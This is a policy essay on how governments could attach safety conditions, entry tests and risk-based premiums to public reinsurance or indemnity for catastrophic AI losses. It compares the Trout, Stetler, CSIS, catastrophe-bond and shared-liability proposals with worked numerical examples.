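# Conditioning access to public AI reinsurance on safety compliance and risk-based premiums

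## Public reinsurance for AI losses and why conditions are proposed

Reinsurance is insurance that insurance companies buy. An insurer that has sold one very large policy, or many policies that might all pay out at once, pays a second company to take on part of the loss. In public reinsurance, the state takes on that part instead. Governments have done this or something similar where private insurers refused to carry the largest losses alone, as the United States did for nuclear accidents in 1957 and terrorism in 2002, and Britain did for terrorism in 1993. Researchers, insurers and some people in the AI industry now propose a similar arrangement for catastrophes that advanced AI systems might cause. In return for taking on the risk, the state can set conditions, such as requiring proof that a developer is careful or charging more to one that is not.

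### How a large loss is stacked

Insurers split a large loss into layers, and each payer pays only once the loss exceeds the layers below. The bottom layer is the retention, which the firm or its insurer must bear itself. Private insurance comes next, followed in some industries by a pool to which every firm contributes. The top layer is the backstop, the state's promise to pay.

CSIS’s *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper that Gregory Allen wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends this order for AI. The figures come from Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, who, as CSIS reports, sketch a private layer of roughly $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. (Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company,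 sells insurance for AI agents; his co-authors include staff of other insurers, of Anthropic and of OpenAI.) Suppose that the pool ends at $20 billion and that the developer keeps the first $50 million, two round numbers that serve only for the arithmetic. A loss of $60 billion then divides like this:

| Band of loss | Who pays | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| First $50 million | The developer | $0.05 billion |
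| $50 million to $500 million | Private insurers | $0.45 billion |
| $500 million to $20 billion | A pool of all frontier developers | $19.5 billion |
| Above $20 billion | The state | $40 billion |

The pool can collect money in advance or bill every member after an accident, as the American nuclear scheme does. Billing afterwards gives each developer a financial stake in how its rivals behave, because every member pays when one has an accident.

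The top layer needs its own terms. In a public comment to the US Treasury, FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, asked for a federal reinsurance programme that would cover cyberattacks to have a trigger (the total loss at which public money starts to flow), a fixed retention, coinsurance (a percentage of the loss above the retention that the insurer still pays), a cap on what the government can owe, and a recoupment mechanism to recover money for taxpayers afterwards. Most of these terms determine how much of the loss stays with the private sector.

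### Whom the state insures

A government can stand behind AI losses in two ways, and a safety condition reaches the developer by a different route in each.

A state that reinsures insurers has no contract with the AI developer, but it can agree to share losses only on policies sold to developers who have passed a safety test. The insurer then writes the test into the policy, checks compliance, and refuses or cancels cover when a developer fails. Because the insurer pays the first layer of losses itself (its retention), it loses its own money if it checks badly. The arrangement depends on insurers being willing to cover that first layer.

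If the state indemnifies developers, it promises to pay their liabilities directly. It can write the safety condition into the agreement or a licence, with no intermediary to weaken it. But no private party has money at stake in checking compliance, so a public agency has to do all of it.

A captive is an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. CSIS notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives. A government that reinsures a developer's captive comes close to indemnifying the developer directly, because the developer owns the insurer that is supposed to police it.

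The other complication is that customers may bear much of the loss. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other model providers offer comparable terms. So if a defect in one model damaged thousands of businesses, those businesses and their insurers would bear much of the cost. The state could reinsure all of those insurers without any developer being party to the insurance or reinsurance contracts. A safety condition would then affect developers only indirectly, for instance if insurers declined to cover companies that use an uncertified model. People outside the business terms, such as those injured in an AI-assisted attack, can still sue the developer, so a safety condition could apply to the developer directly for their claims.

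### Moral hazard, adverse selection and firms that cannot pay

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A developer deciding whether to test a model for two more months before releasing it weighs the lost revenue against the damages it might later pay. If an insurer will pay those damages, the developer has less reason to wait.

Adverse selection occurs when riskier customers are more likely than safer ones to buy insurance at a given price. Suppose one developer has an expected loss (probability times size, summed over the possible losses) of $10 million a year and another has $50 million. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges both $30 million. The safer developer leaves because the premium is three times its expected loss, and the insurer now collects $30 million from a customer with an expected loss of $50 million. Raising the price to $50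 million covers that loss, but the safer developer remains uninsured.

Both problems arise because the insurer doesn't know what the buyer knows. CSIS considers this the most fundamental reason AI is hard to insure. It quotes a mid-2025 survey of the London market in which the Lloyd's Market Association found that underwriters collect little data on how their clients use AI. Insurers have even less information about the strongest models. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that insurers cannot evaluate these models because developers restrict access to them and every leading model now scores near the top on public tests.

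A third problem exists even without insurance. A firm is judgment-proof when the damage it could do exceeds its assets, since no court can collect more than the firm owns. If *p* is the yearly probability of a catastrophe, *H* the harm and *A* the firm's assets, society's expected yearly loss is *pH*, but the firm's is only *pA*. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a safety measure would cut the probability from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. The measure is worth $5 billion a year to society but only $0.5 billion to the developer. If it costs $2 billion a year, a developer that considers only its own losses will not buy it.

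How well real developers fit this description depends on the size of the loss. Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering brought in $81.3 billion more. A company like that can pay a $10 billion judgment. But it has also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, so others would also have claims on its cash. Its market value, above $1 trillion at the offer price, is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because the shares would presumably collapse in the event that produced the claims. For losses in the hundreds of billions, even the richest developers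 look judgment-proof, or nearly so.

### What private insurers sold in 2026

Private insurance cover for AI was limited in 2026, and insurers were preparing to limit it further. In April the technology news site The Information reported that the state commissioners who regulate insurance in the United States had approved more than 80 percent of requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reported that a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of the year. Some of the wording is very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to bar any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

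These numbers mostly reflect what insurers are allowed to exclude, rather than what they exclude in practice. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. For now, most of the exposure falls under what insurers call silent cover, older policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues put the share above 90 percent. Policyholders can rely on this cover only until an insurer contests it or removes it at renewal, and nobody has priced it.

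Insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI, but the limits are small. Armilla sells up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for model errors, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. The largest reported figure for a developer is OpenAI's cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, obtained through the broker Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle one copyright case, and is using its own funds. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. He sells AI insurance himself, but a buyer has made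 much the same point.

That buyer is Anthropic, which told investors in its registration statement for the stock market listing that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to provide matching cover (the National Law Review reproduced the passage). It added that it might fail to obtain cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list many risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, a specialist on public offerings, discussed these long lists in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The passage is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence about the availability of insurance, because Anthropic has presumably asked for quotes.

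The limits are no higher largely because AI losses can be correlated. Ordinary insurance works because fires in different towns happen independently, so premiums from many policyholders cover the losses of a few. Trout and colleagues note that three providers account for over 80 percent of foundation-model deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a single mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 55 kinds of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that most of the supposedly new perils resemble old ones. The clearest exception was the dependence of many insured firms on the same few models. The study used public materials, including marketing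 pages, so it probably overstates how much cover a claimant would get.

Trout and colleagues think the private market as a whole could absorb an AI catastrophe in the low tens of billions, though with strain, and that larger ones are nearly uninsurable without the state. The amount they think the market could absorb is around a hundred times the cover OpenAI reportedly obtained, so part of the gap may close as insurers learn to judge the risk. Trout and colleagues also expect that businesses using AI agents could buy cover in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates.

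The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI risks can be insured would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market should grow as it did for cyberattacks. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some industry figures call the warnings part of a campaign to sell AI policies. These objections are reasonable for everyday claims, such as those over a chatbot's bad advice, but they give little reason to expect private insurers to cover a correlated loss of $100 billion. The cyber insurance market also took about twenty years to mature, according to CSIS.

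### Who has asked for a federal backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop but hold it until a national database of AI incidents exists, because the layers can't be set sensibly without loss data. Trout and colleagues list government backstops among several remedies, alongside an insurer owned jointly by the developers, bonds that pay out after a catastrophe, and special liability rules. The Wall Street Journal story mentions unnamed industry officials who want a government liability backstop. Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning researcher, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance on the nuclear model. His proposal makes developers buy cover rather than having the state promise to pay, though the nuclear model combines the two.

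Several of these advocates have an interest in the outcome. Insurers would keep the predictable lower layers of losses and pass the ruinous top layer to taxpayers. The nonprofit Fathom, which paid for the CSIS paper, developed the idea of licensed private verifiers for AI that the paper recommends. CSIS also argues that if the optimists about private insurance are right, a backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing", but a guarantee can change what a developer does even if the state never pays.

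### Admission, price and retained loss

Public cover makes developers less careful, and the state can restore that care in three ways. It can set an entry test that a developer must meet before cover applies. It can charge a risk-based premium, which rises with the developer's expected loss, instead of one flat premium for all. It can also decide how much of the loss developers bear, through the size of the retention, coinsurance, or recourse, which is the state's right to recover from the developer what it has paid to victims.

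Requiring developers to bear part of any loss is the simplest answer to moral hazard and needs no forecast, but it stops working once losses exceed the developer's assets. A risk-based premium can discourage risk beyond that point because the developer pays it before anything goes wrong, but setting it requires estimating the probability of events that have never happened. An entry test requires less precision, only a judgment that the developer does certain things, but a developer that has passed gains nothing from doing more.

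Without any of these levers, a backstop may leave developers less careful than they would be with no backstop. It weakens a developer's own incentive when the state's layer begins below the value of the developer's assets, because the state then covers losses the developer would otherwise have paid. In the table above, that layer begins at $20 billion, and a developer with Anthropic's cash at the end of September would have had more than $100 billion of its own money above that line. Covering losses beyond a developer's assets has little effect on what it pays, since it could not have paid for those losses anyway. Lenders, large customers and insurers also have less reason to demand evidence of safety once the government covers the worst outcomes, and cheaper capital lets the developer build and release more. The available evidence comes from terrorism insurance. CSIS reports that Trout and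 colleagues describe the American terrorism programme, which charges insurers no premium in advance, as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard. There is more scope for moral hazard with AI, because developers have a good deal of control over the hazard the public would be insuring, whereas terrorism insurers do not carry out the attacks.

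## Proposals that tie the backstop to safety

Since 2024, researchers and insurers have published several proposals for the state to cover the largest AI losses, and most of them hope that this would also make developers more careful. They have worked out in some detail who should pay for which part of a loss, but have written much less about what a developer must do to qualify for the state's cover or what it should pay for it. One plan deals with the price at length but contains no safety test.

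### Whom the state would cover

That plan comes from *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) by Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, who later led the 2026 report by Trout and colleagues. The paper proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program, under which the government would indemnify developers itself. Any developer that trains a model above a threshold of effective compute would have to join. Effective compute is the number of calculations in the training run, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. Trout prefers indemnity to public reinsurance because the government can then act directly on the firms that create the risk, without insurers in between. Mandatory membership also prevents adverse selection, since the safest developers cannot leave. He pairs the program with a liability rule under which the developer must pay even if it was not careless, and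 victims can sue nobody else.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of cover. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rare, very large ones. Stetler draws on precedents from nuclear power, terrorism, crops, floods and medical malpractice. In the American nuclear scheme, however, the pool pays only once private insurance runs out, so it covers only very large accidents. Because Stetler's pool would cover recurring losses, rivals would share the cost of a careless developer's everyday failures. That could weaken the developer's reason to prevent them, unless its contributions rose with its claims.

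Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues model their layers on the nuclear scheme Congress created in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. CSIS does not say whether the state would contract with the insurers or the developers, which leaves open who would check that a developer had met any conditions.

FDD (2025) asked Congress to create federal cyber reinsurance when it renews the terrorism insurance programme, which expires in 2027. That reinsurance could also cover AI losses. If an attacker used an AI model to break into thousands of companies, the scheme might pay much of the bill, though the model's developer would have promised nothing in return.

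### What a developer would have to do to qualify

In the abstract of the April 2025 working paper, Stetler writes that the scheme "enables modular oversight through adaptive eligibility criteria". Presumably a developer would have to meet certain standards to get the federal cover, and the standards would change as the technology did. The abstract gives no example of a criterion and doesn't specify who would write the criteria. The phrase does not appear in the abstract of the version that Stetler published in a law journal later that year.

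Stetler offers the scheme as an alternative to licensing, but it would amount to licensing if the law required every frontier developer to carry insurance and developers could get that insurance only by meeting the eligibility criteria. A developer that failed the criteria could not then lawfully operate. The scheme would differ from licensing only if developers could satisfy the law with private cover alone, without the federal layer.

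Trout would let a developer train a new frontier model only if it took part in the government's most recent survey of experts on AI risk and paid a fee for each training run. A developer with poor security and hasty testing could meet both requirements. The requirements allow this because Trout sees the scheme as similar to a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it imposes on others. A correctly set fee would charge a careless developer for its carelessness, so the state would need no safety test. But if the fee were wrong, nothing else in the program would stop the developer, though Trout says he does not mean the program to replace regulation entirely.

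In the 2026 report, Trout and colleagues write that a government that commits in advance to cover the worst losses can demand concessions in exchange. Their examples are contributions to the premium, rules on transparency and requirements for better security. They do not specify the security requirements, and they call their whole discussion of AI catastrophes preliminary, leaving a full treatment to a future paper. They are more specific about what the government could give insurers. It secretly tests some frontier models for their usefulness in building weapons or mounting cyberattacks, and it could share summary scores from those tests, which no private evaluator could produce. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use the scores in setting prices. The government could also use the scores as an entry test for the backstop, if it set a passing score.

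They also favour clearer liability rules, but warn against replacing liability insurance with something cruder, such as blanket immunity for any developer certified against a standard. Under such immunity, the certificate would be the only check on the developer, and no insurer would lose money if the certificate was wrong.

CSIS recommends a federal backstop and also recommends that governments license independent organizations to check AI systems against safety standards. It presents these as separate steps that governments can adopt on their own, and it does not make verification a condition of federal cover. The two would be easy to link, because CSIS cites a law that works in much this way. The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects makers of antiterrorism technology from some liability once their products have passed a government review. An AI version could open the federal layer only to developers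 that a licensed organization had verified, though someone would still have to decide what that organization should check.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could profit from such conditions. According to CSIS, the company requires its insurance customers to be certified against a standard called AIUC-1. If a public scheme adopted that standard or a similar one, the company would be well placed to sell the private cover beneath the backstop. Fathom sponsored the CSIS research and one of its staff co-authored the 2026 report, so the two documents are not fully independent support for verification. The 2026 report also lists OpenAI and Anthropic employees as authors, but according to a note, being listed does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer.

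Gabriel Weil, a law professor and another of those co-authors, is sceptical of verification bodies that developers choose. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) would instead require liability insurance, so that an insurer risks its own capital on its judgment of the developer.

### Price and retained loss

Under Trout's proposal, the government would set the fee scale each year based on its expert survey. He objects to the old fee for nuclear operators, which multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, because an operator could lower it by building a smaller plant but not by running the plant more carefully. Some of the revenue from AI developers would go to safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add to their contributions, giving more to projects with many contributors.

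The plan does not mention a retention. If the indemnity began with the first dollar of damage, a developer would lose nothing directly when its model caused harm, and the plan would rely on the fee alone to keep it careful. Trout does suggest an expiry date, or a mechanism that shifts more of the risk to developers over time. He also concedes that neither a government nor a company could pay for an existential catastrophe. For risks of that size, the fee can only discourage developers from taking them, since no compensation would follow.

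The proposals built on the nuclear model have the opposite gap. CSIS would have the industry pay for its layer through assessments after an accident, but it does not specify a premium for the federal layer above. In its key judgments, CSIS calls for a backstop modelled on the terrorism programme, but in its detailed recommendation it prefers the nuclear structure, partly because the terrorism programme works as a subsidy. Trout and colleagues suggest spending premium contributions on programmes to manage disruption caused by AI, but they do not give a rate or say whether a riskier developer would pay more.

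The amounts the industry would keep are also less settled than they appear. Nobody has yet proposed and defended dollar thresholds for an AI backstop. The sketch that CSIS credits to Trout and colleagues does not fully match their report. In the report, $500 million is the first layer of the nuclear scheme, whose industry layer is about $13 billion. The low tens of billions is their estimate of private capacity, not the size of a pool. They also draw a diagram of layers for AI, but label its proportions illustrative.

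CSIS pays more attention to the trigger. Congress would have to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the combined losses must be, and which official certifies the event, as the Treasury secretary does for terrorism. CSIS cites the drug company Merck, whose insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied to its losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The two sides fought over roughly $1.4 billion until they settled in January 2024. A vague trigger for an AI backstop could lead to years of similar litigation while victims waited.

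One recent proposal would help with sizing the layers. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to copy the terrorism programme's yearly "data call", in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and insurers estimate what it would cost. They do not ask for a backstop. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider. Each insurer works out whether its losses would exceed its deductible, what share it would still owe, and how much would fall to the government. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the total exceeded $240 billion. Most insurers must take part, and the programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

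This would fill a gap in the CSIS plan, which delays the backstop until a national database of AI incidents exists. Insurers could learn a lot about frequent, small failures from such a database, but it would contain few or none of the catastrophes that the backstop is meant to cover. Insurers can at least use imagined scenarios to estimate the damage from a catastrophe, but not its probability, which they also need to calculate the expected loss. A scenario about an unnamed model also doesn't show which developer is more likely to cause it. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster might be much larger and less predictable than a terrorist attack, but argue that people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001.

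An AI scheme should be careful about copying the way the terrorism programme gets its money back. Insurers first pay a deductible, set as a percentage of their premiums, and above a certain threshold the government pays most of the rest. When total insured losses stay below limits set in law, the Treasury must recover much or all of what it spent through a surcharge on commercial insurance. FDD argues that a well-designed recovery mechanism makes public reinsurance almost free to the taxpayer, which may be true, but the terrorism rules shift the cost to businesses that buy insurance, most of which had nothing to do with the event. If the government did this after an AI accident, a restaurant could pay the same surcharge rate as the developer whose mistake caused it.

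### Catastrophe bonds

The state could also leave it to investors to supply the money. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, some or all of the money pays for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. If none occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

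Each developer would pay a coupon made up of a base rate and a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, a score for its safety practices. To give investors confidence in the score, developers would have to publish information about their risks and admit outside auditors. Reti and Weil think an industry consortium or a standards authority could build the index from the work of testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. The choice between the two would matter a great deal, because a consortium of developers would be grading its own members.

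Reti and Weil do give numbers. They guess that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year. For risks that are hard to model, investors want several times the expected loss on top of it, and Reti and Weil assume four to six times. The yearly cost is then

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money held.

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the resulting $50 million would support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. By one estimate, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

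At the starting size, the price would do little to change a developer's behaviour. Suppose each developer has $100 million of cover, and the safest pays 10 percent and the riskiest pays 14 percent. The riskiest could save $4 million a year by becoming as safe as the safest, but Reti and Weil say the leading companies already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. With $1 billion of cover each, the saving would be $40 million. The disclosure and audits might matter more than the price. Regulators could make them compulsory by requiring a minimum amount of bond cover as a condition of a licence, as Reti and Weil suggest.

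The bonds raise the trigger problem again, which Reti and Weil discuss in more depth than CSIS does. A bond that pays after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. One that pays when something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining control of resources beyond a set amount, would be quick, but it is hard to choose an event that reliably signals a catastrophe. A third kind would pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total, which avoids disputes over fault but spreads the cost of one company's failure over the others. Reti and Weil suggest combining the methods, for example by setting money aside at the first technical sign of disaster and releasing it when a court confirms liability.

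Investors may not want the bonds. Hurricane bonds appeal to them partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, whereas an AI catastrophe would probably bring down AI shares on the same day. Reti and Weil reply that investors could hedge by betting against technology stocks, and that a bond nobody buys at a plausible price would suggest that the risk is higher than developers had assumed. But investors might also avoid a bond simply because they could not tell how risky the developer was. Trout and colleagues make this point, citing how much more AI companies know than everyone else, and conclude that bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. They add that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market, because the full amount must be held in reserve.

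### Shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one frontier AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay the damages, all the others would have to cover the rest. Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, borrows the idea from the associations through which American insurers pay a bankrupt member's claims after its own resources run out.

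If a catastrophe cost $300 billion and the developer at fault could pay only $100 billion, four other developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent would owe $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion. Friedman expects that the prospect of such a bill would lead them to watch one another closely, agree on safety practices, demand audits and share research that makes every model safer. He suggests exempting this cooperation from antitrust law.

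Friedman has a good answer to the charge of moral hazard. A judgment-proof developer already leaves its victims with the loss, and moving that loss to its rivals at least puts it on companies that know enough to object. He would also require the developer at fault to pay everything it can first, with exceptions, for instance where the company is close to an important safety discovery and its collapse would do more harm. A company that expected to qualify for an exception would have less to fear from an accident. To limit this, Friedman would treat the rivals' payments as a loan that the company must repay.

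The formula for the shares is weaker. Friedman wants each developer's share to reflect its riskiness, and he says that a safer firm would therefore owe less. He proposes to approximate riskiness with the computing power a developer uses, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI, but all three measure size. A developer that doubled its testing or cut its safety team would owe the same as before. The shares would reward care only if the formula also included some measure of safety, which the Catastrophic Risk Index is meant to provide.

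The scheme also requires the other developers to be able to pay right after a disaster, which would presumably have cut their own revenue and share prices. Victims would bear any losses beyond what the developers could jointly pay. Trout and colleagues argue that a government cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. If they are right, the state would still be the payer of last resort under this scheme, but without having collected premiums or set conditions beforehand.

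The schemes compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who gets cover | Condition for cover | Who sets the price | What the industry keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | Developers above a compute threshold | Join the expert survey and pay the fee | The government, using the survey | No amount given |
| Stetler | Frontier developers, with federal reinsurance for the largest losses | "Adaptive eligibility criteria", which the abstract does not define | The abstract does not say | Private insurance and an industry pool |
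| Trout and colleagues | Frontier developers, through layers | Possibly security and transparency rules | Not stated; premiums possible | Lower layers of illustrative size |
| CSIS | Insurers or developers, left open | None stated; verification is a separate recommendation | No premium named for the federal layer | Private cover and an industry pool |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Nobody; insurers estimate losses | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
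| Reti and Weil | Developers that issue bonds | Audits and public disclosure | Investors, with a surcharge from a safety index | Everything above the bond |
| Friedman | Victims of a developer that cannot pay | None | A formula based on size | Everything it can pay |

Most of these designs also assume that a developer will be legally liable for the damage. Friedman acknowledges that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found developers at fault. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the same point about liability insurance generally, which works poorly when harm is spread thinly over many people or has no clear chain of causes. Some feared AI catastrophes would cause this kind of harm. If thousands of attackers each used several companies' models, victims might be unable to show whose model caused their loss, and even a developer that had failed every safety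 test might owe them nothing.

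## Whether developers would accept the conditions

A safety condition on public cover applies only to developers that take the cover. Some proposals would require them to take it, and others assume they would want to. A developer that considers only its own losses would not want the cover at full price.

### What the cover is worth to a developer

For illustration, suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $200 billion loss. The expected harm is 1% × $200 billion = $2 billion a year, and anyone covering the whole loss would have to charge at least that much to break even. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is 1% × $50 billion = $0.5 billion a year, and it will not willingly pay $2 billion for coverage. The other $1.5 billion is expected harm for which it could not compensate victims.

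In general, the full price exceeds the developer's own expected loss by *p*(*H* − *A*), the yearly probability times the harm beyond the developer's assets. Weil concludes that the market alone is unlikely to cover the largest catastrophes, because developers have little reason to insure liabilities that they could not pay. They have even less reason if they expect the state to step in after a disaster.

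Developers want some insurance. OpenAI has bought a policy for emerging AI risks, though Dey (2025) notes that one person familiar with it put the limit well below the reported $300 million, and an insurer says the largest developers would buy billions more. This demand is unsurprising, because a company has good reason to protect its assets, but it has little reason to buy cover for losses beyond them, which is the cover the public most needs.

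Customers might push a developer to buy catastrophe cover. Business customers routinely turn away suppliers that cannot prove they have insurance, according to CSIS. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability cover, so in 2012 the United States and its European allies reduced Iran's oil exports by cutting off the insurance. If AI customers insisted on catastrophe cover in the same way, few developers could refuse. However, a port suffers directly when a tanker spills oil, whereas much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who are not customers. Weil therefore thinks that customer demand is too weak a signal. A bank that buys an AI agent wants to know that someone will repay it if the agent loses its money, but it cares much less about whether strangers would receive compensation after a pandemic.

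Lenders may have more influence. When insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the September 2001 attacks, major construction projects stalled because bank loans often required it. Banks that finance data centres could write a similar term into their loans. But a lender mainly wants its money back, so it would probably accept cover that protects the borrower's assets up to the size of the debt.

The state can offer something more valuable, a legal cap on the developer's liability. In the example, a cap of $20 billion would save the developer 1% × ($50 billion − $20 billion) = $0.3 billion a year. A backstop that began paying at $20 billion would be worth the same. Protection that starts below the value of the developer's assets makes the scheme more attractive to join, but it also weakens the developer's incentive to be careful.

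Developers value protection from liability. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would shield frontier developers from liability for mass casualties, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill required a safety and security protocol, though a developer could avoid this requirement in some circumstances. If a legislature granted this protection in return for a protocol alone, it would have little left to offer developers for accepting stricter tests or paying a premium.

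### Why the riskiest developer may stay out

A second developer in this example has the same assets and could cause the same $200 billion loss, but with a yearly probability of only 0.25 percent. Entry is voluntary, and the state charges each developer its full expected loss. Coverage would bring each developer $0.8 billion a year in extra sales and cheaper borrowing. The careful second developer already does most of what the safety test requires, while the careless first one would have to spend heavily and delay some releases.

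| Yearly amounts, illustrative | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Cost of passing the test | $0.1 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Total cost of joining | $0.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Own expected loss avoided | $0.125 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Commercial benefit | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Total benefit of joining | $0.925 billion | $1.3 billion |
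| Decision | Joins | Stays out |

The lower-risk developer joins the scheme, while the one that stays out accounts for $2 billion of the $2.5 billion in expected harm. Passing the test would presumably make that developer safer, but even if its risk and premium halved, joining would cost it $1.6 billion, more than the $1.3 billion benefit.

This is the reverse of adverse selection. The state can tell the two developers apart, and charging each a premium that reflects its risk drives the careless one away, since *p*(*H* − *A*) grows with *p*. Both would join at a flat premium of $0.6 billion, but the state would then collect $1.2 billion a year against expected losses of up to $2.5 billion, and the careless developer would pay no more than the careful one.

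Overconfidence could make this worse. Economists have found markets in which cautious people buy insurance and overconfident people go without, a pattern called advantageous selection. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) leaves open whether firms behave this way. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) suggests that the AI company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the chance of a catastrophe. If the careless developer believed its risk was 0.1 percent, it would consider $0.2 billion a fair premium and the state's price ten times too high.

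### Large balance sheets and captives

A developer that stays out of the public reinsurance can often reassure customers and lenders with its own money. In the 2025 article, Trout concluded that a $20 billion judgment, about the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company, would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, each of which has hundreds of billions of dollars in assets. He was less sure about the start-ups, but Anthropic's cash has since grown to several times $20 billion.

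A developer can also set up a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its parent company. Alphabet and Microsoft already have captives. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI might draw on its roughly $60 billion in investor money for self-insurance.

A captive lets its parent avoid an outside insurer's markup, deal with less paperwork and buy reinsurance directly. The parent also shares less information with outsiders, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to have someone independent examine the developer. The premium moves from one part of the company to another, so a careless developer gains little by reducing it. A captive also has no other customers to lose if it takes on too much risk, whereas an ordinary insurer's credit rating would fall and customers might leave.

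A well-funded captive insurer would help victims, because the money would be set aside before an accident, but it would do little to make an accident less likely.

### Voluntary entry, a duty to insure, or a licence

A voluntary program is the easiest to enact, but the state can then require only what developers will accept. Each additional requirement risks losing the developers that would find it hardest to meet.

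A legal duty to carry catastrophe cover removes that choice and gives the careless developer a much stronger reason to reduce its risk. Without insurance, halving its risk saves it $0.25 billion a year in expected losses. If it must buy full cover at a risk-based price, halving its risk saves $1 billion. Insurers also gain, because they can help a customer become safer without worrying that it will then drop its policy.

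Weil favours requiring developers to carry insurance and compares this to the requirements on drivers, contractors and nuclear operators. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, and the insurers would assess the developers. He thinks Congress could add the requirement by amending the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers.

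A duty can be enforced only if the penalty is large enough. In the example, the careless developer would be $1.3 billion a year better off if it ignored the law. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that California's 2025 transparency law for large AI companies limits financial penalties to $1 million. It would take 1,300 fines of that size every year to make the developer comply.

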